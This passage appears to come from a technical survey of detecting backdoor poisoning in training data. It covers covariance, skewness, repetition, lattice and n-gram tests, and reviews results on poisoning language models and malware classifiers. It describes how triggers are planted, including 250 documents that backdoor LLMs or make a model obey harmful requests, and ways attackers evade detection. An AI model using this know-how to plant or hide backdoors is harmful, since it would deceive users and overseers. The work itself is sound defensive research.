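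Yu (2026), in *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs*, extended the method to rule out a larger family of tests for a problem about random graphs. These tests, called polynomial threshold functions, use only the sign of a polynomial. They can therefore succeed even when a few extreme values give the polynomial a huge variance, a case in which the usual advantage calculation is uninformative. Yu's result does not cover sparse PCA, where the bounds described here limit only the averages and variances of polynomials.

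## Poisoned data as a mixture: signals the covariance leaves out

Poisoned data have the same covariance as the Gaussian spiked model but different higher moments. A fast test could use that difference without contradicting any theorem about the spiked model. Both models add a random multiple of the sparse direction v to each clean example. In the spiked model, the multiple is a Gaussian number with variance θ, so every example carries some of the pattern, with the sign reversed in about half. In poisoned data, once the defender has subtracted the average, the multiple is (b − ε)|δ|, where |δ| = a√k is the trigger's length. In the running example, one image in twenty carries nearly the whole pattern, and the others shift slightly in the opposite direction.

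The table below compares the signals in poisoned data for a trigger with k = 16, a = 0.7 and length |δ| = 2.8. This is about the weakest trigger for which the earlier calculation guarantees that the exhaustive scan succeeds. The table gives the size of each signal divided by its sampling error for 5,000 images.

| Statistic | In one affected coordinate | Along v |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (if the clean mean is known) | 2.5 | 10 |
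| Variance | 1.2 | 19 |
| Third central moment | 0.4 | 27 |

Chance alone produces deviations of about four sampling errors among 3,072 coordinates, so no single coordinate reliably stands out. All three signals are strong along v, and the third moment is the strongest, but the defender does not know v.

### Comparing means with a trusted sample

A defender who knows the clean average of every coordinate can look for the shift εa directly, by sorting the coordinates by how far their averages have moved and taking the top k. For tests based only on the mean, fast algorithms therefore do as well as those with unlimited computation. Variance is harder because the variance along a direction depends on how coordinates vary together, so the best set of k coordinates cannot be chosen one coordinate at a time.

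An average over 5,000 images has a sampling error of 0.014. A cutoff of 4.3 times this error gives a 5% false-alarm rate across all coordinates. At k = 16, the test then detects 95% of triggers with a ≈ 0.95, or 61 colour steps, whereas the diagonal test needed a ≈ 1.2 and PCA needed 1.15. Knowing the clean means thus narrows the range of a in which only the scan succeeds from 0.7–1.15 to 0.7–0.95.

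The range disappears with enough data. For a fixed poison fraction, the smallest a that the mean test can detect shrinks like 1/√n, while the scan's shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4). If the constants for both tests stay the same, the mean test can detect a smaller a than the scan once there are more than about 17,000 images of one class.

The clean means must be accurate, however. If the defender estimates them from 5,000 trusted images, the error of the comparison grows by a factor of √2 and the required value of a rises to about 1.3. With 500 trusted images it rises to about 3.2, which is more than a pixel of average brightness can change. The trusted images must also come from the same source, since a difference of four colour steps in one pixel's average would trigger an alarm.

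### Skewness

The third central moment measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is zero for any Gaussian. In poisoned data, b − ε equals 1 − ε with probability ε and −ε with probability 1 − ε. The average of its cube is

ε(1 − ε)³ − (1 − ε)ε³ = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε).

The noise z is symmetric and independent of the coin, so it adds nothing to the third central moment along v, which is ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)|δ|³, or about 0.043|δ|³ at ε = 5%.

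On clean data, the sampling error is √(6/n) for a third moment and √(2/n) for a variance. Relative to these errors, the third moment gives the stronger signal once |δ| exceeds √3/(1 − 2ε), about 1.9. The same threshold applies to a single coordinate, with a in place of |δ|. When coordinates are tested one at a time, the variance is therefore the better statistic for faint triggers and the third moment for very strong ones.

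Skewness is more useful when the defender does not know the clean covariance, because a large variance is then no evidence of a trigger. Verzelen and Arias-Castro derived separate limits for this case. For two groups of unequal size and identity covariance, the best test needs a squared length |δ|² of about

(k log(d/k)/n)^(1/3),

and the fast test they propose needs about (k³ log(d/k)/n)^(1/3). This is a gap of k^(2/3) in |δ|², or k^(1/3) in a. With a known covariance, the gap in a is only k^(1/4). Their tests replace the third moment with a signed second moment, which counts squared deviations on one side of the centre as positive and on the other as negative. They did so because they could not control the third moment on clean data well enough to prove that it achieves the best rate. They conjecture that no polynomial-time test does so. Their limits assume that the share of the smaller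 group does not shrink as n grows, so they do not cover very rare poison.

A skewness test also resists the rescaling attack described earlier. Shrinking the support coordinates by 2% across the dataset restores their variances to 1 but does not change their skewness. The defender still needs to know how skewed clean pixels are, because a pixel that is usually dark has a skewed distribution even without a trigger.

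An attacker can remove the skewness by adding δ to half of the poisoned images and −δ to the other half. This cancels both the shift in the mean and the third moment, but the variance along v still rises by ε|δ|². The fourth moment is then the first to differ from that of the Gaussian spike. The drawback for the attacker is that the model has to learn two patterns, each from half as many examples.

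### Few poisoned images and a strong trigger

The balance between these signals changes when poison is rarer. The table below gives the smallest a at which each fast test catches 95% of triggers with 5% false alarms, for k = 16 and 5,000 Gaussian examples.

| Fast test | 250 poisoned images | 25 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each coordinate, clean means known | 0.95 | 9 |
| Variance of each coordinate | 1.2 | 3.5 |
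| Third moment of each coordinate | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Largest eigenvalue (PCA) | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| Largest single value in the data table | 2.7 | 3.5 |

With a tenth as many poisoned images, the mean test needs a shift about ten times as large, but the third-moment test needs one only about twice as large. The mean goes from the most sensitive of the five statistics to the least. A pixel of average brightness can shift by only about 2, so none of these tests would detect 25 poisoned images at such a pixel.

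When poison is rare, it helps to look at the data table itself. The trigger adds a to every entry in a block of εn rows and k columns, and the defender doesn't know which rows or columns they are. Ma and Wu (2013), in *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection*, analysed a square version, where the table is p × p independent Gaussian noise and the mean of a hidden k × k block is raised by λ. Searching over all blocks detects the hidden one once λ is above 2√(log(p/k)/k). Summing the whole table works once λ is much larger than p/k². Checking the largest entry is a fast test that works once λ is above 2√(log p), however small the block.

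Under the planted clique conjecture, Ma and Wu proved that no fast test succeeds when λ is below both 1/(6√(log p)) and p/k^(2+c), for some fixed c > 0. The gap therefore exists for blocks smaller than about p^(2/3). For larger blocks, summing the table's entries is as good as any test, up to constants.

In this model the clean mean is known to be zero, but a gap remains because the share of affected rows, k/p, shrinks as the table grows. When k is below √p and λ is below 1, the average of an affected column shifts by less than its sampling error. A trusted clean mean therefore closes the gap only if the poison fraction does not shrink too quickly.

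Poisoned data give a rectangular block, which the theorem does not cover, but the scan over blocks is easy to extend to this case. With 250 affected rows among 5,000, a union bound over all choices of rows, columns and signs guarantees detection at a ≈ 0.77 for k = 16 and a ≈ 0.45 for k = 55. The scan over variances needed 0.7 and 0.5. At k = 55, a test that uses the two-cloud shape can therefore have a slightly better guarantee than one that uses only the covariance, although both are far too slow to run.

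If the trigger brightens every coordinate it touches, summing the whole table detects 300 affected coordinates at a ≈ 0.17, or 11 colour steps. This assumes independent noise, but the overall brightness of photographs varies so much that the sum would be far noisier than the model predicts.

### Hardness for two equal groups

Hardness results for mixtures do exist, and they show that the spike's thresholds survive in some cases. Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, studied two equally large Gaussian groups centred at w and −w, where w has k nonzero entries. The covariance is I + wwᵀ, so the spike strength θ is |w|². For polynomials of degree D, they showed that the squared low-degree advantage is at most a constant times

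nθ²/d + nθ²D/k²,

provided θ is somewhat below the levels at which the two terms reach 1. Up to logarithms, those levels are √(d/n) and k/√n, the same as for the Gaussian spike. Replacing the Gaussian multiple with a fair coin toss therefore gives low-degree tests no significant help. When θ is far below both levels, the advantage tends to zero, and low-degree tests do no better than guessing.

Löffler and colleagues state a version of the low-degree conjecture for this problem, which would extend the result from polynomials to all fast tests. Recent counterexamples to the general conjecture do not refute this version. They also prove that any fast algorithm that groups the rows better than chance can be turned into a fast detection test, so row recovery is hard wherever detection is.

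Their paper contains an exception that matters for visible triggers. If at least one coordinate shifts by more than a large constant, a fast algorithm can sort the rows with about as few examples as an algorithm with unlimited computation would need. A plausible explanation is that one such coordinate gives a rough label for each row, and comparing the averages of the labelled groups then reveals the other coordinates. This turns the problem into one about means, where the search is easy. The theorem does not specify the constant and covers only groups of equal size.

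Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models*, extended the low-degree bounds to any number K of equally large groups whose centres differ only in the same k coordinates. They measure separation by Δ², half the squared distance between the closest two centres. Up to logarithms, an exhaustive search over groupings and columns recovers the groups once Δ² exceeds

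1 + √(kK/n) + k√K/n.

Low-degree polynomials need about 1 + min(√k, √(kK²/n)) + k/√n, unless the separation is large enough to cluster the rows without using sparsity. Even and colleagues explain the last term in each formula by the order of the steps. A fast algorithm has to find the relevant columns before it knows the groups, which gives the term k/√n. The exhaustive search can effectively find the groups first and then find the columns by comparing group means, which gives the term k√K/n.

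For K = 2 and 5,000 rows, k/√n is below 1 until k reaches about 71. Below that size, the leading 1 dominates both formulas, so sorting rows into two equal groups has no appreciable computational gap. The limit there comes from the overlap between the groups, which more computation cannot reduce.

### Hardness for unequal groups

A mixture of two equal groups has no skewness, so these bounds leave open whether the third moment of poisoned data could help a fast test. Brennan and Bresler (2020) addressed unequal groups in *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries*, through the problem of robust sparse mean estimation.

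In robust sparse mean estimation, an analyst wants to estimate the mean μ of d-dimensional Gaussian examples, where μ has only k nonzero entries. With clean data, about k log d examples are enough for a fixed accuracy, and a fast method achieves this by setting small entries of the sample mean to zero. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the examples, the number required with unlimited computation is still about k, up to logarithmic factors, but the best known fast algorithms need about k².

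An adversary can defeat the simple method by drawing the corrupted examples from a second Gaussian centred at −(1 − ε)μ/ε, which makes the mean of the whole dataset zero. Centred backdoor data have exactly this form, since the clean images have mean −εδ and the poisoned ones have mean (1 − ε)δ. Brennan and Bresler's proof goes through an intermediate problem of this kind, which they call an imbalanced sparse Gaussian mixture.

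By their theorem, no fast test can tell corrupted data with a sparse mean from pure noise when n is well below ε³k² and k² is well below d. This holds for |μ| up to about √ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For poisoned data |μ| is ε|δ|, so |μ| near √ε corresponds to a spike strength θ near 1, where the known fast tests need about k² examples. If ε is constant or shrinks very slowly, the barrier for fast tests is therefore close to the one for the Gaussian spike. The theorem applies to every polynomial-time test, including those based on skewness.

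The factor ε³ makes the result much weaker when poison is rare. At ε = 5%, the factor is 1/8,000. For 5,000 images, the condition requires k well above 6,300 and d well above 40 million, so the theorem does not cover the running example.

The same paper contains a more general theorem for mixtures in which each example carries a random multiple of the hidden pattern, equally likely to be positive or negative. This includes the attacker who uses δ and −δ in equal numbers. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem rules out fast tests when n is below k², k² is below d, and |δ|² is below about 1. The last condition means that θ is below ε. Colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, with k = 100 and 5,000 examples, satisfy the first two conditions. At 5% poison, the theorem then covers only θ below 0.05, whereas the scan over variances needs θ of at least 0.31, so the theorem applies only to triggers that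 the scan could not detect either.

These theorems assume slightly more than the usual planted clique conjecture. The clique must stay hard to detect even if the solver is given a division of the vertices into k groups with exactly one clique vertex in each. Brennan and Bresler checked that low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms still fail with this hint. In a longer paper, *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020), they generalise the assumption to other small leaks of information about the clique. They use it to derive hardness for a wider range of problems, and note that no known reduction obtains these gaps from the ordinary conjecture.

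### Exact repetition

So far the trigger has been a shift added to noisy values. A trigger that overwrites pixels instead gives each affected pixel exactly the same value in every poisoned image. The Gaussian model cannot capture this repetition, because Gaussian values never repeat. To account for computers storing only finitely many digits, Ma and Wu rounded each entry to about 4 log₂ p binary places and proved that such fine rounding does not change the difficulty. Colour values have only 8 bits, so repeats are common and their frequency is informative.

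Suppose the clean values of a pixel were spread evenly over the 256 possible levels. Each level would then occur in about 20 of 5,000 images, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A stamped trigger adds 250 images to one level, raising its count more than 50 standard deviations above the expected number. One pass over the data is enough to count the images for all 3,072 × 256 ≈ 786,000 combinations of coordinate and level. A cutoff of 48 images keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 3%, and about 30 stamped images would be enough to exceed that cutoff.

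This test does not depend on a. At 5% poison, a stamp with a ≈ 1.03 leaves a pixel's variance unchanged, so the diagonal test cannot detect it. A stamp with a = 0 leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the variance by only 5%. Both are as easy to see in the histogram as a bright stamp.

Some pixel values are more common than others in ordinary photographs. Overexposed skies contain many pixels at the maximum value, deep shadows contain many at the minimum, and product photographs often share a plain background. In the handwritten digits of the BadNets experiment, nearly every image has the same dark value in the corner. An attacker who stamps pure white on pixels that are often overexposed could hide the trigger among these natural repeats. Repeated combinations of values are less likely to occur naturally. A stamped 2 × 2 patch fixes 12 colour values at once, and 250 varied photographs are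 unlikely to agree exactly on all 12 unless they share a background or a border.

The attacker can also add a little random noise to the stamp. If the noise spreads each value evenly over 11 neighbouring levels, each level gains only about 23 images, too few to exceed the cutoff reliably. If the clean histogram were flat, a defender who counted over ranges of 11 levels would still find an excess of about 16 standard deviations. But in a natural histogram, a bump that wide is much less suspicious than a single tall bar. Resizing or compressing the stamped images spreads out the values in a similar way.

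### Lattice methods

Exact structure in the data can also let an algorithm succeed where the lower bounds suggest the problem is hard. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), Zadik, Song and colleagues considered examples that have a value of exactly +1 or −1 along a hidden direction u and are standard Gaussian noise in all perpendicular directions. The variance along u is 1, so the covariance is the identity and PCA cannot detect u. The third moment along u is zero, as it is for clean data, so the distributions first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 instead of 3.

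Low-degree bounds suggest that a fast algorithm needs about d² examples to recover u and the signs. Zadik and colleagues do it in polynomial time with d + 1:

1. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, so find numbers λᵢ for which the sum of λᵢzᵢ over the examples zᵢ is zero.
2. Project this relation onto u. The projection of zᵢ is its hidden sign xᵢ, so the sum of λᵢxᵢ is also zero. The unknown direction has dropped out of the equation.
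3. Search for whole numbers xᵢ that satisfy the equation. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm does this by looking for a short vector in a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors.
4. With the signs known, solve a system of linear equations for u.

A random equation of this kind would almost never have a solution in small whole numbers, so finding one identifies the signs. The calculation uses very fine digits of the data, which low-degree polynomials do not capture. The method fails if the values along u deviate from ±1 by noise that shrinks only like a power of 1/d. With such noise, one problem the method solves becomes provably hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

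Zadik and colleagues' data contain plenty of Gaussian noise, but none along u. They distinguish such data from data whose noise is independent of the signal and affects every direction, and low-degree bounds are persuasive only in the second case. An additive trigger on Gaussian data falls in the second case, because the clean noise z is present along v in both poisoned and clean examples. A stamp does not, because it removes the noise from its support in the poisoned rows.

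They point out that planted clique is also free of noise in this sense, since randomly resampling a small share of the edges would destroy the clique. The mixture theorems of Brennan and Bresler avoid this weakness because they also hold under the assumption that it is hard to detect a hidden group of vertices that are merely more densely connected than the rest.

The lattice method also works in a sparse case that looks more like poisoning, where a fraction ρ of the examples have the value ±1/√ρ along u and the rest are exactly zero. Low-degree methods then need about ρ²d² examples. For ρ = 5% and d = 3,072, they need about 24,000, while the lattice method needs 3,073. However, the lattice method still requires the clean examples to have exact values along u, and clean photographs vary at the pixels that a stamp covers. Only the 250 poisoned rows are exact, and the defender does not know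 which they are. At this dimension, the published algorithm would also need each number to more than 10¹⁵ binary digits. For stamped images, counting repeated values is the practical way to use exact structure.

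## Patches, phrases and rare tokens: when the search for the support is easy

The hardness results above assume that any k coordinates may form the support. Many triggers are more restricted, because a sticker covers neighbouring pixels and a phrase consists of consecutive words. A 3 × 3 patch has only 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, whereas nine scattered pixels can form about 3 × 10²¹ different sets. At a billion sets per second, checking all the scattered sets would take about 100,000 years, and checking the patches would take less than a microsecond. The exhaustive scan is a fast test when there are so few possible supports, so the statistical-computational gap closes.

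### The scan over a short list

Suppose the defender knows that the support is one of M particular sets of k coordinates. The derivation of the scan's threshold carries over almost unchanged. Berthet and Rigollet cover each support with a grid of at most 9ᵏ directions, so the union bound now runs over at most M × 9ᵏ directions. To keep the false-alarm probability below η, it is enough to set

t = log M + k log 9 + log(1/η),

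and the scan succeeds once θ exceeds a constant times

√((k + log M)/n).

If any k coordinates can form the support, log M is about k log(d/k), which recovers the earlier limit. For the 900 patches, log M is only 6.8. The term k remains because the defender does not know which of the patch's 27 colour values the trigger raises and which it lowers.

Even a defender who knew the position would have to find that direction. This is ordinary PCA with k coordinates instead of d. It needs θ near √(k/n), and a slower test gains at most a constant factor. Searching the list therefore loses little sensitivity as long as log M is no larger than k, and it takes one eigenvalue calculation per position, on a 27 × 27 matrix. Using a fast test for patches loses only a constant factor in θ, whereas Berthet and Rigollet put the loss for unrestricted supports at a factor of about √k.

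The table below applies this to nine pixels in the running example (k = 27, 5,000 images, 5% poison), with a 5% rate for each kind of error. It uses a standard tail bound for the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix, which has better constants than the grid.

| Search | Candidates | θ it detects | Shift a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nine pixels | 3 × 10²¹ blocks | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 3 × 3 patches | 900 blocks | 0.34 | 0.51 |
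| 3 × 3 patches that brighten every value equally | 900 directions | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary PCA on the whole image | none | 1.0 | 0.88 |

Restricting the search to patches lowers the smallest detectable shift only from 0.65 to 0.51, but the unrestricted scan is infeasible. Without the restriction, the defender would have to use something like PCA, which needs a shift of 0.88. The defender does not need to know the patch's size. The image contains 51,984 rectangles of up to 8 × 8 pixels, and scanning all of them raises the θ needed to detect a 3 × 3 patch only from 0.34 to about 0.36.

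*Do algorithms and barriers for sparse principal component analysis extend to other structured settings?* (2023) contains a theorem of this kind for estimating the direction v. The coordinates are the nodes of a binary tree, and the support must be a connected subtree that includes the root. There are at most (2e)ᵏ/(k + 1) such subtrees, so log M is proportional to k. Apart from a small logarithmic gap between the paper's upper and lower bounds, the error of the best estimate therefore shrinks like √(k/n) instead of √(k log(d/k)/n), so the structure again reduces the amount of data needed by only a logarithmic factor.

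The closest results for blocks of neighbouring cells concern shifted means. *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices* (2023) considers an n × n table of noise that contains k × k blocks with a raised mean. Scanning every possible block is efficient if the rows and columns of a block must be consecutive, since there are at most n² positions, but takes exponential time if they can be arbitrary. *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection* (2026) allows the shift to vary from cell to cell according to a known template, and finds the same difference in running time.

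### Natural correlation and moving patches

The calculation assumes independent pixels, which is least accurate within a patch because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Suppose every pair of the 27 values in a block had a correlation of 0.9. On clean data, the variance along the direction that brightens them all would then be 24.4, with a sampling error of about 0.5, so a spike of 0.34 in that direction would be hard to distinguish from the error. In every perpendicular direction the clean variance would be only 0.1, so a checkerboard patch with the same θ would more than quadruple it. A defender should therefore compare each block's covariance with that of the same block in trusted images or in other classes, instead of with the identity matrix. With this comparison, high-contrast patches are easier to find than the table suggests, and plain bright ones are harder.

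An attacker can also move the patch from image to image. With 250 poisoned images and 900 positions, most positions carry no poison, and the covariance at any one position hardly changes. The defender would have to count how often each 3 × 3 block of values occurs anywhere in any image. Natural blocks of plain colour also repeat, but a distinctive patch would stand out.

Some attackers scatter their triggers. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) optimise which pixels to change and how to change them, under limits on the number of pixels and the size of each change. Neither a list of patches nor a count of repeated blocks covers such a trigger.

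### Words and phrases

Text can take the same form as the image data. Each document is a row, each word is a column, and an entry is 1 if the document contains the word. The columns can also be tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that language models process. Inserting the same k words into m documents fills a block of m rows and k columns with 1s.

A rare token is the simplest case. If it occurs naturally in 10 of a million documents and the attacker inserts it into 250 more, its count rises by about 80 standard deviations. The defender has to check every token in the vocabulary, but with 100,000 tokens, a cutoff of about five standard deviations keeps false alarms rare for all but the rarest tokens. For those, the defender can keep false alarms rare with a cutoff based on the exact distribution of small counts.

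A fixed trigger phrase appears in counts of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), even if none of its words is rare. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, but a dataset of N tokens contains at most N of them, so the defender has at most N candidates to check. Consecutive words correspond to neighbouring pixels in an image, with the advantage that the counts do not depend on where in the document the phrase appears.

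An unordered combination of common words is harder to find. Suppose the trigger is several words that each occur in 10% of documents, scattered through the text in any order. The table below gives the effect of 250 poisoned documents among a million, assuming that there are 1,000 such candidate words, that words occur independently, and that the defender knows their natural frequencies.

| Count | Natural number of documents | Rise, in standard deviations | Combinations to check | Cutoff for 5% false alarms |
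|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 100,000 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| Pairs | 10,000 | 2.5 | 500,000 | 5.2 |
| Triples | 1,000 | 7.9 | 166 million | about 6.4 |

Counting triples of words reveals the trigger, but counting single words or pairs does not. Each additional word makes the natural count ten times smaller, while the poison still adds about 250 documents. There are also more combinations to test, but the cutoff rises only slowly with their number. Computing time grows like the cube of the number of candidate words for triples and like the fourth power for quadruples. The defender must count larger combinations when the poison is fainter relative to the natural frequency of its words.

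Words in real text do not occur independently. "Goal", "team" and "match" appear together in sports reports far more often than their separate frequencies imply, so a defender needs a model of natural co-occurrence, and any error in that model limits how well the test works.

### What the theorems do not cover in text

For rare tokens and fixed phrases, the argument needs only a tail bound for counts and the union bound. It gives a guarantee if documents are independent and the natural frequencies of the tokens and phrases are known. The guarantee does not cover real language, where neither condition holds exactly.

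The hardness theorems discussed so far do not settle whether unordered combinations are computationally hard to find. Brennan and Bresler's reductions to sparse PCA produce Gaussian data. Berthet and Rigollet's earlier reduction produces a binary table, but each value has probability ½, as if each word occurred in half of all documents. Few words are that common, and the proof does not automatically extend to words that occur in 10% or 0.1% of documents. The sparse PCA threshold does not transfer directly either, because counts of rare events have large higher moments, which tests like the triple count use.

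*Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) proves a related theorem for binary data. Whether a gap exists depends on the shape of the hidden subgraph, and in the setting the paper analyses, there is a gap exactly when the subgraph's density grows like a positive power of the size of the graph. Documents and words can be drawn as a graph, with an edge wherever a document contains a word. A trigger then joins every poisoned document to every trigger word. But real documents differ in length and topic, so their edges are far from the independent coin tosses the theorem assumes.

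### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In the running example, the attacker controls 5% of a class. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that an attacker on a language model may need a far smaller share. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each poisoned document was the opening of an ordinary text followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

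The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models required no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

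The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that carry a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed. But the study covers only a few simple behaviours and does not show that the number stays constant in models with more than 13 billion parameters. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. In a test on smaller models, the later training that turns a model into an assistant removed the backdoors from pretraining.

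For a defender who relies on the covariance, extra clean data then dilutes the spike, as pooling the ten classes would in the running example. If m examples carry the trigger, ε is m/n, and for small ε

θ ≈ (m/n)ka².

The spike therefore shrinks like 1/n, while every covariance threshold, including the exhaustive scan's, shrinks only like 1/√n. For the spike to stay detectable, m would have to grow like √n. The table below shows the case of 250 images with a 3 × 3 patch and a = 1 as the class grows.

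| Images in the class | θ | Patch scan needs | PCA needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.078 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0097 | 0.025 |

PCA fails at 50,000 images, and the patch scan fails at 500,000. More computing time would not help, because in the larger classes the spike is too weak for any test that uses only the covariance.

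Counting extreme images avoids much of this dilution because the count, unlike the variance, ignores the millions of ordinary images. In the same example, suppose the patch brightens every value it covers. The defender projects each image onto the direction of a patch position and counts the images whose projection exceeds 5.2, the length of the trigger. At the right position, about half of the 250 poisoned images exceed this threshold. A clean Gaussian image exceeds it with probability 10⁻⁷, so the expected number among five million is only 0.5. Photographs have more extreme values than the Gaussian model predicts, so the real margin would be smaller. For a stamped patch, the defender can count exact repeats instead.

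The same reasoning applies to phrases. If a phrase occurs naturally c times in the training data, the standard deviation of that count is about √c. In a search over all phrases in 260 billion tokens, a count must rise by between seven and eight standard deviations to stand out. Adding 250 copies is enough for phrases that naturally occur up to about 1,000 times, or once in 260 million tokens. Most made-up strings and many combinations of ordinary words are rarer than this. Existing tokens are usually too common for this search to work, since with a vocabulary of 200,000 the average token occurs 1.3 million times in such a dataset, and 250 more occurrences would not stand out.

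However, the defender does not know c for a string seen 250 times. Names, licence notices and website menus all repeat, so a list of strings with a few hundred occurrences would be enormous. The defender could shorten it by comparing what follows each string. In the gibberish attack, random tokens follow every copy of the trigger, which is much rarer than repetition. This comparison would help less if the attacker's target behaviour looked like ordinary text.

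Counting also requires the trigger to be a fixed string. Souly and colleagues note that other researchers have used sentence structure, writing style and strings that change with the input. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of trigger in computer code. Fixed triggers insert the same useless code every time, grammatical ones generate varying useless code from random rules, and adaptive ones fit the surrounding program. Exact counting suits only the first kind. Without a defence, all three succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Against a grammatical trigger at 5% poisoning, a defence based on a network's learned features left attack success at 100% with its usual settings but cut it to 4.29% after tuning.

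### The malware case

The columns of an ordinary table have no neighbours and no order, so a defender has to shorten the list of possible supports in another way. In malware detection, the defender can leave out features that the classifier barely uses, because an attacker gains little from changing them.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. The attacker puts a trigger into harmless programs and submits them to the services from which security companies collect training data. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify labels. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless programs, and then labels malware with the same trigger as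 harmless.

The attack altered only eight of the 2,351 features, chosen by their estimated influence on the classifier's decisions. When the most effective version poisoned 6,000 programs, 1% of the training set, the classifier recognised fewer than 3% of the triggered malware samples it had previously caught. A more realistic version limited the attacker to the 17 features that a tool could change in real programs without breaking them.

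Severi and colleagues tested three defences against the 17-feature version. The most successful, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags examples that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Run on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs. Run on the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 when the attacker had chosen each feature's value separately, but it also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 clean programs. Cutting the features from 2,351 to 32 reduces the number of possible eight-feature sets from about 2 × 10²² to about ten million. An isolation forest does not search these sets one by one, but it also benefits from the removal of thousands of irrelevant features.

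The defence failed when the attacker chose values that already occurred together in harmless programs, finding just 204 of the 6,000 poisoned programs for one classifier and 175 for the other. This stealthier trigger was also weaker, since both classifiers still caught about 83% to 85% of the triggered malware with no defence applied.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, keep only the 16 most important features and group the programs labelled harmless into clusters. They assume that the largest cluster is clean, train a classifier on it and the malware, and repeatedly add the clusters that the classifier predicts best. Poisoned clusters tend to be left until last, and the defender then discards them or overwrites their important features. The method needs no trusted clean data, and it reduced attack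 success by up to 90% in tests on malware and network traffic with up to 5% of the data poisoned.

Stealthier triggers are no longer necessarily weak. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) chose harmless programs that resemble malware, instead of random ones, to carry the triggers. On the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER, triggers with co-occurring values succeeded against 87% and 72% of malware samples, and an isolation forest found between 0% and 3% of the poisoned examples. Triggers with rare values succeeded about 98% to 99% of the time, but the forest found all the poisoned examples. Co-occurring values chosen by a new method succeeded 99% of the time on the 2024 data, with only 10% of the poisoned examples found. The researchers changed the feature tables directly without building working programs, so the results probably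 overstate what an attacker could achieve.

*CatBack* (2025) extends the attack to tables with categorical columns by converting categories into numbers, so that a trigger can use any column. It reports success rates of up to 100% on five datasets, in settings that included 1% poisoning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) places the poison in the example rows that a model receives when it makes a prediction, so a defender who checks only the training data would miss it.

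An isolation forest looks for unusual rows, but co-occurring values make poisoned rows look typical. Counting how often combinations of values appear might work better. Severi and colleagues report that hundreds or thousands of clean programs already contain such a trigger's combination of values. If 1,000 do, adding 6,000 poisoned programs multiplies the count by seven, which chance cannot explain. But the defender would need to know that the count was 1,000 before the attack. Harmless software also contains many dense groups of similar programs, and Severi and colleagues say the attack is so hard to defend against partly because these groups are difficult to tell from the attacker's.

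## Sparse in pixels, dense in learned features

Whether a trigger is sparse depends on the coordinates the defender uses to represent the data. A one-pixel trigger changes three of an image's 3,072 colour values, but it may change every feature that a neural network computes from the image. Some widely used defences look for poison in these features, where the sparse PCA thresholds for pixels do not apply.

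### The same trigger in other coordinates

Take examples with only four coordinates, which on clean data are independent with variance 1, and a trigger that adds 2 to the first. Suppose the defender replaces the coordinates with four features:

- ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)
- ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)
- ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)
- ½(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)

The trigger (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). Its length is still 2, and the clean features are still independent with variance 1, because the map is a rotation. At 5% poison, the spike strength θ is 0.19 in both coordinate systems, but k rises from 1 to 4. Before the rotation, one variance rises by 0.19, more than nine times its sampling error for 5,000 examples. Afterwards, each of the four variances rises by only 0.0475, or about 2.4 sampling errors.

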